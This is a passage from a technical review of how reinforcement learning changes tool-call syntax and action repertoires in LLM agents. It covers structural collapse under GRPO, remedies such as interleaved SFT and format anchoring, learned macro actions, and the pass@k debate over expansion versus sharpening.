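Rejections more than doubled even though the model solved more tasks. Merging the separately trained copies or changing the number of turns per attempt may have contributed. The K2 Team's explanation is that reinforcement learning didn't optimize for this format. In this case, SFT repaired syntax after reinforcement learning, the reverse of the usual order.

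These results refute the loose form of the common view, that reinforcement learning changes only planning and efficiency whatever the reward. They can't refute the strict reading, which concerns only pure outcome rewards, because all the clear repairs in this section involved a reward for syntax. The NetHack agent is still the best evidence against the strict reading, though it is imperfect. Nor can these results refute the comparative reading for pure outcome rewards. But when the reward penalizes invalid calls, syntax can change at least as much as strategy, as it seems to have done in the K2 Team's search agent.

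The conditional reading fits the evidence best. Syntax improved where it had been unreliable and errors reduced reward, but it hardly changed in the tool-use agent, which made almost no errors before training. The Terminus-2 results show that reliability depends on both the checkpoint and the format. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 43.6 turns per attempt in that harness, which rejected about 3% of its responses. A developer who had measured reliability only with the tool-use agent's interface would have expected almost no rejections.

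## When does reinforcement learning break syntax?

In the clearest case so far, a small model that at first wrote valid tool calls ended up writing only the tag that opens a call, followed by the token that ends its turn. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls this structural collapse. The training reward contained no format term.

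### From valid calls to an empty tag

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B were trained with GRPO on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a version of the BFCL benchmark in which the model calls several tools over a conversation. A rollout received a reward of 1 if it left the tools in the right final state and its calls matched the reference path, and 0 otherwise. Only calls that parse can match the path, so this reward should have favored valid syntax.

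The researchers sorted the models' outputs into four states.

| State | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy tool call | Matching tags around valid JSON | A complete call to a tool named `search`, then the end of the turn |
| Healthy response | Plain text without tool tags | A sentence about querying the database, then the end of the turn |
| Polluted | Text with stray or unclosed tags | "The result is", an opening tool-call tag, then the end of the turn |
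| Collapsed | No content | An opening tool-call tag, then the end of the turn |

Early in training, Qwen2.5 wrote tool calls and plain-text replies correctly and kept them separate. Later, fragments of tool tags appeared in the plain-text replies, and eventually empty calls became the most common output. In the log example, the model opened a call and stopped before naming `run_shell`.

The table shows average success on four kinds of BFCL-V3 task. ToolACE is a separate dataset of tool calls.

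| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| GRPO alone | 0% | 1.5% |
| SFT on BFCL tasks | 16.75% | 20% |
| SFT on BFCL tasks, then GRPO | 17.25% | 0% |
| SFT on ToolACE, then GRPO | 17.25% | 0% |

These are scores for the final checkpoints, so a model that improved and then collapsed gets a zero.

The collapse of Qwen2.5 is better evidence against the strict reading than the NetHack agent's improvement, because Qwen2.5 was rewarded only at the end. The check on the calls meant this was not quite a pure outcome reward, but the check didn't favor broken calls over valid ones. Qwen2.5 trained smoothly when SFT came first, although GRPO then added only half a point to the score from SFT on the same tasks.

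Qwen3 collapsed even after SFT had raised its score to 20%. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a difference in format between SFT and reinforcement learning. Qwen3 normally reasons before acting, and to turn this off during reinforcement learning, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block before each action. The SFT examples had no such block. The researchers support their explanation by comparing training with and without the reasoning tokens. Without the mismatch, the collapse would seem to be the strongest evidence against the conditional reading, on which syntax stays fixed where SFT has made it reliable. If they are right, SFT had made the calls reliable in one format and GRPO then sampled them in another. The K2 Team's 375-billion-parameter model had a similar problem in a terminal harness it hadn't trained in.

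Hao and colleagues show that the control tokens became more common, but they do not explain why the reward favored them. The low success rate may have contributed. If a model succeeds in 3.5% of attempts and each group consists of eight attempts at one task, only about a quarter of the groups contain a success. A lone success gets an advantage of +2.65 on every token, including any stray tag it contains. Some tasks also withhold a tool or a piece of information, so the right response is to make no call until it is provided. An empty turn also makes no call, so it might not have been penalized. Once every rollout in a group has collapsed, GRPO has no signal with which to correct the model.

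### Does the ability to use tools survive?

Hao and colleagues argue that the model could still use tools, but that the broken control tokens hid this ability. They tested the Qwen2.5 models on another benchmark, ACEBench, using both Qwen's native format, which they had used in training, and ACEBench's own template for calls.

| Training | Native format | ACEBench format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.6% | 26.0% |
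| GRPO alone | 0% | 24.75% |
| SFT on BFCL tasks | 24.1% | 0% |
| SFT on BFCL tasks, then GRPO | 6.5% | 0% |

The model that scored zero in its training format did almost as well as the untrained model in the other format, so the collapse had not destroyed the model's general ability to choose a tool and fill in the arguments.

But this doesn't show that the collapsed model had a hidden skill learned in training, because GRPO may have had little effect on how the model behaves in a format it never used during training. That would also explain why it scored slightly below the untrained model and not above it. Neither model solved any of the multi-turn tasks in the ACEBench format, so the result is not evidence about the multi-turn ability that GRPO was supposed to improve.

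A better test would start with a run that improved before it collapsed. Researchers could use constrained decoding to make the collapsed model write a valid opening and tool name, then check whether it fills in the arguments as well as it did at its peak. If it does, the model kept that skill when its syntax broke.

Under either explanation, the damage was largely limited to one format. SFT had the opposite effect to GRPO. It preserved most of the model's score in the native format but reduced its score in the other format to zero. A developer who relies on SFT to secure the syntax may therefore secure only one call format.

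### Valid calls under greedy decoding, broken calls when sampled

A checkpoint can also have unreliable syntax that ordinary tests miss. Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely token. Reinforcement learning has to sample, so less likely tokens also appear. If the correct tag has a probability of 0.6 and a rival tag 0.4, greedy decoding produces the correct one every time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 makes the likelier tag somewhat more likely, but still produces the wrong one about 36% of the time.

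Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *ParaVT* with a model that answers questions about long videos. The model uses a tool to cut out segments of the video for closer inspection, and can request several at once. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 97,000 examples and then applied GRPO with a reward for accuracy and format. The fine-tuned model wrote well-formed output under greedy decoding, but when GRPO sampled from it at temperature 0.7, it often switched to a different tag, which introduces Python code instead of JSON, left tags open and gave no properly marked answer.

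Much of the problem existed before reinforcement learning began. The table gives the share of sampled rollouts with each element in the correct form.

| Stage | Closed reasoning block | Valid tool call | Closed answer block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After SFT | 51.8% | 47.4% | 30.1% |
| After 9 steps of GRPO | 26.8% | 18.2% | 19.6% |

The fall in valid calls could partly reflect a change of strategy, because the model was also learning to skip the tool. But the model also closed fewer reasoning and answer blocks, which skipping the tool can't explain, so its syntax did get worse. The size of the fall is uncertain because the second row covers only 56 rollouts, the number that one training step produces from seven tasks. Yang and colleagues also report that tool calls had dropped to nearly zero by step 7, which doesn't fit perfectly with their finding that 18.2% of these rollouts from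 step 9 contain a valid call.

This case is consistent with the conditional reading, because the checkpoint's syntax was unreliable under the sampling that GRPO used. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that a format reward solves the problem. The K2 Team's penalties removed most invalid calls within 30 steps, but in this case the syntax deteriorated despite a reward for correct format. In a separate run, the researchers rewarded only format for 160 steps, and the average format reward stayed at 0.13.

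Yang and colleagues suspect that tool-calling habits from before SFT compete with the format that SFT teaches. To test this, they gave the same training to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which started with much weaker tool-calling habits. Its format stayed nearly perfect, but it made no tool calls in 520 steps. This fits their explanation, although a model that never calls a tool also has fewer tags to get wrong. They acknowledge that the two models also differ in many other ways.

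In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on the rival tag instead of its native one. During reinforcement learning, the model still wrote the native tag in 5.4% of rollouts, although that tag never appeared in the SFT data. It wrote the newly learned tag in only 1.8%. Evidently, SFT doesn't fully determine how a model writes its calls, and patterns from earlier training can return once the model samples freely.

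A third experiment excluded structural tokens such as tags from the updates, so that GRPO trained only on the content between them. The format reward still fell from 0.13 to 0.11 in 11 steps, so updates to other tokens can change the tags even when GRPO doesn't train on them directly. But the run was short and the format was already poor, so this is only weak evidence about how to protect good syntax.

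### Calls that run less and less often

An agent can keep using its tools even while the content of its tool arguments deteriorates. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) follows Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as it learns to solve mathematics problems with Python, with a reward that depends only on the final answer.

| Measure | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts with at least one call | 67.8% | 72.1% |
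| Calls that run successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Calls per correct rollout | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per incorrect rollout | 1.13 | 2.03 |

Accuracy on separate test problems peaked at 39% at step 200 and fell to 27% by step 500. By then, the model with the tool was less accurate than the reference model without tools, which scored 35%.

The calls fail mostly because of what their arguments contain, since the paper counts code that raises an error or times out as a failure. Retries also inflate the failure rate. The model called the tool again 89% of the time after a failed first call, compared with 12% after a successful one, so a single hard problem can produce several failures. But retries don't account for the whole rate, since about 51% of first calls on the evaluation problems failed at step 500.

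The paper attributes the decline to how GRPO distributes credit among tokens. The credit for closing braces cancels out only if they are equally common in successes and failures, but an agent that retries after errors writes more braces when it fails.

The version of GRPO in this experiment normalizes rewards over turns. For a group with both correct and incorrect rollouts, the average credit that tool-call tokens contribute per generated token is

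C_tool = (M · σ / N) · (m⁺ − m⁻)

M is the number of turns in the group, N the number of tokens the model wrote, and σ the standard deviation of the reward across turns. The last two terms, m⁺ and m⁻, are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect rollouts. The credit is negative whenever incorrect rollouts average more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones.

Suppose the correct and incorrect rollouts contribute eight turns each, so their advantages are +1 and −1. If correct rollouts contain 50 tool-call tokens per turn and incorrect ones 120, these tokens' advantages sum to 8 × 50 − 8 × 120 = −560. The average advantage of a tool-call token is then about −0.41, whether or not its call worked.

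In the experiment, this credit was negative in 404 of 500 training batches (81%). When the researchers recalculated it by weighting every rollout equally instead of every token, it was negative in only 8% of batches. Long failed rollouts therefore account for most of the negative credit.

It's less clear that this blame caused the calls to fail. Tool use rose slightly, although blame on calls would be expected to reduce it. The total negative credit across many tokens also doesn't determine how each token's probability changes, because the tokens occur in different contexts. Tags are tool-call tokens too, so the mechanism could just as well weaken tags as code, but the paper doesn't report separate success rates for tags and code.

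Earlier work found that long rollouts can destabilize training in other ways. *RAGEN* (2025) described an "echo trap", which *When Credit Turns Against Tools* summarizes as reasoning becoming repetitive and rollouts losing their variety. That is closer to a failure of strategy than of syntax.

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) observed something closer to structural collapse in *SimpleTIR* when they trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B, without any SFT, to solve mathematics problems with Python. Training was stable when the model wrote a single response, but with several turns the gradients became huge and performance collapsed.

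They argue that the problem starts with tool results, which can look quite unlike the text the model learned from. After reading one, the model is more likely to sample an improbable token. That token becomes part of the context for the next turn, making more improbable tokens likelier. In one of their examples, the text was nonsense by the fourth turn. Improbable tokens can receive very large updates, so a few such rollouts can damage the model.

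Many of these rollouts contained what Xue and colleagues call a void turn, which has neither a complete code block nor a final answer. Often the model had sampled the end-of-turn token too early. Hao and colleagues' empty call would also count as a void turn. These failures also affected the model's strategy. The sound early turns of a failed rollout get the same negative advantage as the broken last turn, which pushed the model back towards answering in a single turn.

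### Remedies

#### Alternating reinforcement learning with SFT

Hao and colleagues compared several ways of showing the model correct solutions during reinforcement learning. The success rates are again for BFCL-V3.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO alone | 0% | 1.5% |
| Replace one of eight rollouts with a reference solution | 1.5% | 0% |
| Give the model hints in two of eight rollouts | 0% | 0.75% |
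| Alternate GRPO with SFT on failed tasks | 20% | 23.25% |
| The same, plus SFT on written reflections | 25.75% | 19.5% |

In the fourth method, the researchers collected tasks on which every rollout had failed and fine-tuned the model on the reference solutions. The fifth method also trained the model on GPT-5 mini's analyses of what had gone right and wrong. Both methods prevented the collapse and beat SFT alone for Qwen2.5, but for Qwen3 the fifth ended slightly below SFT alone.

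Simply adding correct solutions to the rollouts didn't help. Hao and colleagues suggest that when GRPO trains a model on text it wouldn't have written itself, the model's output changes too abruptly.

The successful methods also made the models more dependent on the training format. With ACEBench's own template, Qwen2.5 scored 8.75% after the fourth method and 12% after the fifth, down from 26% without training. These methods give the model more information than GRPO alone does, so stability doesn't fully explain their advantage.

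#### Anchoring the format

Yang and colleagues found that an ordinary format reward wasn't enough, so they started every response with the tag that opens the reasoning. They added a reward for closing the reasoning and completing the expected sequence of blocks, and a penalty for never closing the reasoning. They also varied how many frames of the video the model saw at the start. With only four frames, the model often needed the tool to find the answer, so calling the tool could earn a higher reward.

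The average format reward rose from 0.13 to a peak of 0.64, with a mean of 0.41 over the run. These numbers make the repair look larger than it was, because the reward scores several parts of the format rather than measuring the share of valid outputs, and its scale can change when the researchers add terms. After 19 steps, 52.6% of sampled rollouts contained a valid call, compared with 47.4% before reinforcement learning. A rollout that answers directly doesn't need a call, but only 41.1% of the sampled rollouts had a closed answer block. The remedy reversed the damage from GRPO and improved somewhat on the checkpoint, but it didn't make the syntax reliable.

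Both parts of the remedy seem to matter. Varying the frames without the extra format reward raised tool use to 1.36 calls per rollout but left the format reward at 0.10. With the extra format reward alone, format improved to 0.35 and the model made 0.19 calls per rollout. Fixing the opening tag without rewarding the closing ones did not help, and after nine steps only 9.5% of rollouts contained a valid call.

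Repairing the format also made little difference to accuracy under greedy decoding. On one benchmark, accuracy was 62.1% with the remedy and 62.0% with plain GRPO, and the largest gain on any benchmark was about three points. A developer who looked only at greedy scores could miss most of the breakdown in format.

#### Filtering out broken rollouts

Xue and colleagues' method leaves out of the update any rollout with a void turn. This stabilized training, and the 7-billion-parameter model reached 50.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 22.1% for a version trained without tools. Filtering by token probability didn't stop the instability, probably because the right threshold is hard to find and training still penalizes sound early turns for later failures.

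*Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extends the filter to argument content. Its method discards an incorrect rollout if all its tool calls failed to run, and drops tasks on which all rollouts succeed or all fail. With Qwen2.5-7B, this method had smaller swings in gradient size and higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than a filter that checked only format.

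Filtering out rollouts ruined by malformed calls also removes the negative advantage that would teach the model to avoid such calls. Successful rollouts can still make valid calls more common, but a direct penalty like the K2 Team's gives a clearer signal.

The benefit also depends on the model. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* compares Xue and colleagues' filter with GRPO that uses turn-level normalization but no such filter. On six mathematics benchmarks, the filter averaged 27.5% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 39.7% with a 3-billion-parameter one, below the 28.6% and 39.9% scored without it.

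#### Correcting the credit for tool calls

That paper's method raises the advantages of tool-call tokens just enough to keep their average from being negative. It also compares the rewards of rollouts with and without tools and uses the difference to adjust the tokens that open a call or an answer. Finally, it keeps calls from earlier successful rollouts and trains the model to reproduce them, much like SFT.

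The method raised the averages to 33.2% and 43.5%. For the smaller model, removing any one of the method's three parts lowered the average by about three points. This supports the idea that misplaced blame harms tool use, but the replayed calls were as useful as the corrected credit. Replaying calls resembles Hao and colleagues' interleaved SFT, except that the model wrote the examples itself. That might make it less likely to lose other formats, though the paper doesn't test this.

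### Are small models and high learning rates to blame?

The learning rates in these experiments weren't unusually high. Hao and colleagues used one millionth, as did the main experiments in *When Credit Turns Against Tools*. Yang and colleagues used two millionths. Hao and colleagues even suggest that stable multi-turn training may need larger learning rates than reinforcement learning normally uses.

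Other features of the experiments are more likely to limit what we can conclude from them. Hao and colleagues had only 300 training tasks. If their batch size of 60 refers to tasks, 300 steps would take the model through the set about 60 times. They also used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001, which did little to keep the model near its starting point. Yang and colleagues updated their model on 56 rollouts at a time and did not have enough compute to repeat the full training with different random seeds.

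Most of the detailed evidence also comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models usually make more reliable calls before reinforcement learning and succeed more often, so they should produce fewer groups in which a broken call gets credit for being part of a rare success.

Larger models can break down too. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on programming, terminal and office tasks. Tool use failed and the reward collapsed when each batch contained only one kind of task and the kinds alternated, but training remained stable when every batch contained all of them.

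Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the model changes between generating a rollout and learning from it. To save time, their system generates new rollouts while it updates the model, so the rollouts come from a slightly outdated version. Switching tasks may increase this change. With mixed batches, Qwen3.5-27B's overall score on five agent benchmarks rose from 43.6 to 60.1 without an additional SFT stage.

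A late collapse isn't necessarily a syntactic one, though. Raoof and colleagues' coding agent failed because its attempts ran out of time.

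## Does reinforcement learning build new actions out of the old ones?

In a controlled experiment, reinforcement learning produced single-step actions that the model's earlier training had never demonstrated. This is evidence against the common view that SFT supplies a fixed set of basic actions and reinforcement learning only changes which ones the agent uses and in what order. The new actions had the same syntax as the old ones, so a count of malformed steps would not have detected them.

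### Planning tokens and execution tokens

To test whether a set of basic actions stays fixed, researchers first have to separate those actions from planning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical solutions in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*. They collected phrases of three to five tokens from correct solutions, grouped phrases with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. Typical examples are "let's try a different approach" and "but the problem mentions that". They counted tokens inside these phrases as planning and all other tokens, including formatting, as execution.

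During reinforcement learning, most of the models Wang and colleagues studied first became much more confident about execution tokens. That confidence then leveled off, while the variety of planning phrases kept growing along with accuracy and solution length. In stronger models, the early phase was short or absent. Wang and colleagues argue that execution improves first because a single calculation error can ruin a solution, so a model gains little from better plans until its calculations are reliable.

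This pattern resembles the conditional reading, but formatting and arithmetic both count as execution, so the results don't show how much of the early change was in syntax.

Labeling tokens by recurring phrases also misses any plan that the model doesn't state. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), which identifies planning tokens by keywords, acknowledges the same gap. In the log example, the call that lists the directory would count as execution, although looking there is a strategic decision. Conversely, a model can write "let's try a different approach" and then continue as before, and the phrase would still count as planning. Wang and colleagues got similar curves after removing a random 30% of the phrases, but a shorter list is open to both kinds of error too.

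They also had GPT-4o classify the errors in failed solutions, a method that doesn't depend on the phrases. Planning errors fell more than other errors in every model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the other errors didn't fall, so growing confidence about execution tokens doesn't necessarily mean better execution.

Their training method, HICRA, raises the advantage of each planning token by 20% of its absolute value, so +1 becomes +1.2 and −1 becomes −0.8. It beat GRPO on most benchmarks, for example by 31.0% to 24.9% on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B-Base, though results for a Llama model were mixed. They leave tool-using agents to future work.

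### A task with fully known rules

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided the labeling problem by using an artificial symbol-rewriting task in which a program can classify every step. They compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning on the same task.

The task has an alphabet of 20 symbols. Each symbol has one to three possible expansions, each a string of two to six symbols. No two expansions are the same, so each contracts back to exactly one symbol. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on random chains of single expansions and contractions, which are the task's primitives. They then used GRPO to train it on long strings, each made by repeatedly expanding one symbol, to contract each one back to the original symbol.

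In one of the paper's examples, "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a". The model can therefore reduce "bae" to "a" in two primitive steps. In the paper's notation, each line gives the current string, the positions and rule of the contraction (marked C), and the result:

```
bae | 1 2 C c>ae | bc
bc | 0 1 C a>bc | a
```

A macro contraction does the same work in one step:

```
bae | 0 2 C a>bae | a
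```

The grammar has no rule that turns "bae" into "a", but the step is valid because it combines two of the grammar's rules. The model can also contract two separate parts of a string at once, which the paper calls a parallel contraction. A step that is not primitive, macro or parallel is spurious.

The reward was 1 if the output was well formed and ended in the right symbol, and 0 otherwise. To be well formed, the output had to follow the notation and start each line with the previous line's result. The reward did not depend on whether the contractions were valid, so an output with a spurious step could still earn a 1.

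The researchers made shortcuts necessary by limiting each attempt to 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, the shortest solution that uses only primitives fits. At difficulty 2 it is one step too long, and each higher difficulty adds another step. Training used difficulties 1 to 3, and the tests went up to 5.

### Macros replace primitives

Before reinforcement learning, the model almost never solved the harder problems, even with many attempts. The table shows the share of the 16 test problems at each difficulty that the model solved at least once.

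| Difficulty | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 12.5% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 0% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model failed all of its roughly 33,000 attempts at the two hardest levels. Afterward, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts.

The few early successes at difficulties 2 and 3 must have included a non-primitive step, valid or not, because the primitive solutions were too long. So the starting model occasionally wrote such steps. Training included these two levels, so GRPO could reward some of these shortcuts. The model could then apply what it learned to levels where it had never succeeded.

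At first, successful attempts consisted mostly of primitive contractions, and training made the model better at them. Macros began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook primitives around iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions appeared later. By the end, most macro steps reused a rule from an earlier checkpoint, so the model had built up a repertoire rather than finding a new lucky shortcut each time.

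Rejection fine-tuning, which trains only on successful attempts, improved faster at first but then stopped improving. It also led the model to try many shortcuts, most of them spurious. GRPO, which also learns from failed attempts, produced fewer spurious steps and more valid macros.

The starting model's training data also mattered. Macros emerged reliably only if it contained contractions in sustained runs. Data with a similar share of contractions scattered throughout worked much less well. If this holds for agents, SFT examples that show whole sequences of calls may better prepare a model to form shortcuts than examples of isolated calls.

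### Macros in a pretrained language model

Each macro in the symbol task is a fixed string, so the small model could have memorized the useful ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates such as AND and OR. The model had to simplify each circuit step by step.

The researchers replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens to keep the model from relying on what it already knew about logic. SFT taught the model what the tokens meant and how to eliminate one gate at a time. GRPO then rewarded the correct final answer, with a limit of 128 tokens.

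The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose one-gate-at-a-time solutions fit within the limit, but rarely solved those whose solutions exceeded it, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per circuit. All of these solutions contained at least one valid macro.

The table shows how often the trained model correctly applied four macros that SFT had not demonstrated. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which is true if exactly one of its inputs is true, so Y ⊕ Y is always false.

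| Macro | Needed during GRPO | Correct uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model had learned general operations rather than particular strings. It also extended them to a third macro that training never required. Like the first two, this macro removes a part of the circuit whose value never changes. The model never correctly applied the fourth macro, which needs a different idea.

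### A macro is both an action and a product of strategy

A macro is a single step that replaces what was originally a sequence of steps. It is a low-level action in that the model writes it in the same form as any other step. But the model learned it because a whole plan had to fit within a token limit, which is a matter of strategy.

A terminal agent could do the same. After enough training on tasks like the log example, it might start with `zgrep -ci timeout /var/log/server.log*`, which counts matches in both the plain and compressed logs. The JSON around the command would be unchanged, but the argument would have new content and the agent would make fewer calls. Training would therefore have changed both the disputed layer and the strategy.

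This complicates Yao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning largely preserves an agent's skills. With their prepared list of 60 skills, they can confirm that the old skills are still there, but they would miss any new skill that isn't on the list.

*CUA-Gym* (2026) reports something similar in agents that operate a computer through mouse clicks and keystrokes. During reinforcement learning, the agent went from about one tool call per turn to between 1.4 and 1.9, although it wasn't explicitly rewarded for this. For example, it would click "File", "Export" and "PDF" in a single turn. It didn't bundle actions when it had to see the result of one before taking the next, such as when an action depended on a network response. The paper attributes the increase to the limit on steps per task, which made attempts that bundled predictable actions more likely to finish in time.

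These bundles are a weaker example than the macros, because the agent still writes out every click. In NetHack, Cupiał and colleagues' agent used skills that combined many moves, but the developers had written those skills.

Agents don't necessarily learn shortcuts if they have plenty of turns. Zhu and colleagues gave agents eight attempts at each task and varied the number of turns allowed. The agents trained with reinforcement learning did clearly better than the original model when they had many turns, but their lead shrank when they had few, and on some tasks they did worse. Training that varied the turn limit improved performance across limits.

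### New solutions or more frequent ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can do or only makes its existing successes more frequent. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts solves a problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@64 of about 47%. If the original model catches up with the trained one at large k, reinforcement learning has mainly made existing successes more frequent, which researchers call sharpening. If the trained model stays ahead, researchers call it expansion.

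Much of the evidence for sharpening comes from mathematics. In Verma's run with Qwen3-14B, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. These fractions match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may come from a single problem.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, found sharpening in a model that used a tool. They compared versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME problems, with and without a Python interpreter. The interpreter raised pass@k, but in both settings the models without reinforcement learning matched or overtook the models with it as k grew.

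There is also a theoretical argument for sharpening. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) cites a theorem that reinforcement learning can't give positive probability to an output that had none before. But the softmax function gives every token a positive probability, so the theorem rules out very little unless the sampling settings exclude some tokens. In practice, it matters more whether a solution is common enough to turn up during training. A macro can have a positive probability from the start but be too rare to use until training makes it common.

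### Does SFT cause the sharpening?

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that the earlier SFT stage causes sharpening. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens. Starting from intermediate checkpoints, they compared reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. SFT and reinforcement learning used the same mathematics questions.

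Reinforcement learning without prior SFT raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. After SFT, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so little was left to discover.

But after the first 10 billion tokens of pre-training, direct reinforcement learning and the two-stage pipeline ended with similar pass@32 scores. In the pipeline, SFT had produced the increase before reinforcement learning began. "Expansion" and "sharpening" here describe changes from different starting points more than different final abilities.

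Some of the expansion may also have come from learning the answer format. The checkpoints couldn't reliably follow instructions to answer a question, so the researchers showed them eight worked examples during testing. The trained models needed no examples, and their reinforcement learning included a reward for following the format. With about 23 solutions per problem instead of one, SFT alone had a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than direct reinforcement learning.

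Other results don't fit the rule that reinforcement learning sharpens a model after SFT but not without it. Deng and colleagues found sharpening in a model that apparently had no separate SFT stage before reinforcement learning. *AuXSpec* (2026) found expansion after SFT in a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts, the model solved 96.3% of problems after reinforcement learning, up from 85.7% after SFT alone. It solved 33 problems that it hadn't solved before reinforcement learning, and no longer solved one that it had.

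### Complete solutions have to turn up during training

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) better explains why the results differ. It distinguishes whether a model can perform each basic step from whether it ever samples a complete solution. A model that never samples a complete solution learns nothing from an outcome reward.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping from nine to zero. Each problem combined two to four operations. The reward required every step to be correct, which is stricter than a pure outcome reward. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B before and after GRPO. In every row, the model could already perform each operation separately without error.

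| SFT before GRPO | pass@1 | pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each operation separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The same model and training method produced three different outcomes, depending on the number of combined examples. With none, GRPO had nothing to reward. With 100, it raised pass@1 and pass@64 by similar amounts, which looks like expansion. With 300, pass@64 had little room left to rise, so most of the gain was in pass@1, which looks like sharpening.

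A Gemma model seemed to be an exception because it solved none of the test problems before GRPO and 47.6% afterward, without any combined examples. Qu then found that before training it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for GRPO to improve the model.

*Select and Improve* (2026) also found that some combined examples are needed. After SFT on two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts, but it brought no improvement without the two-part examples.

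Partial credit can help when a model never produces a complete solution. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on programming tasks it had never solved, first rewarding it for the share of tests its code passed. After the reward switched to all or nothing, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped suddenly and eventually reached nearly 100%.

### Evidence from tool-using agents

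Bansal and colleagues and Qu both studied models that used no tools. The most direct evidence on agents comes from *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which extends pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of tool use. Extra attempts can't always replace extra rounds. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first find the director's name and then search for that person.

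They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. One copy was trained with SFT on 200 example trajectories, and another with GRPO on the same 200 questions, with a reward for the correct answer. GRPO started from the original model, although it usually follows SFT. The table shows how many of 100 test questions of each kind each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The models could use up to five rounds of search, except on the mathematics questions, which allowed no tools.

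| Questions | Original model | SFT | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the GRPO agent solved five questions that the original model had missed, and missed one that the original had solved. On a single attempt, the agent did slightly worse than the original model (33.5% against 36.3%). It did better only when given more attempts, which is the opposite of the pattern that sharpening would produce.

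Zhai and colleagues call this an expansion of the agent's capabilities, but the evidence is weak. If training had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur about 22% of the time. A model that solves a question once in a hundred attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts. At step 850 of 1,000, the GRPO agent solved 78 of these questions, only one more than the original model.

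The contrast with SFT is stronger. The GRPO agent solved nine dependent-search questions that the SFT agent missed, and missed one that the SFT agent solved. A split this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. SFT also narrowed the agent's searches. On average, in 64 attempts at a question, the original model used 40 different sequences of searches, the GRPO agent 46 and the SFT agent 15. The SFT examples all followed a fixed template, so more varied examples might have done less damage.

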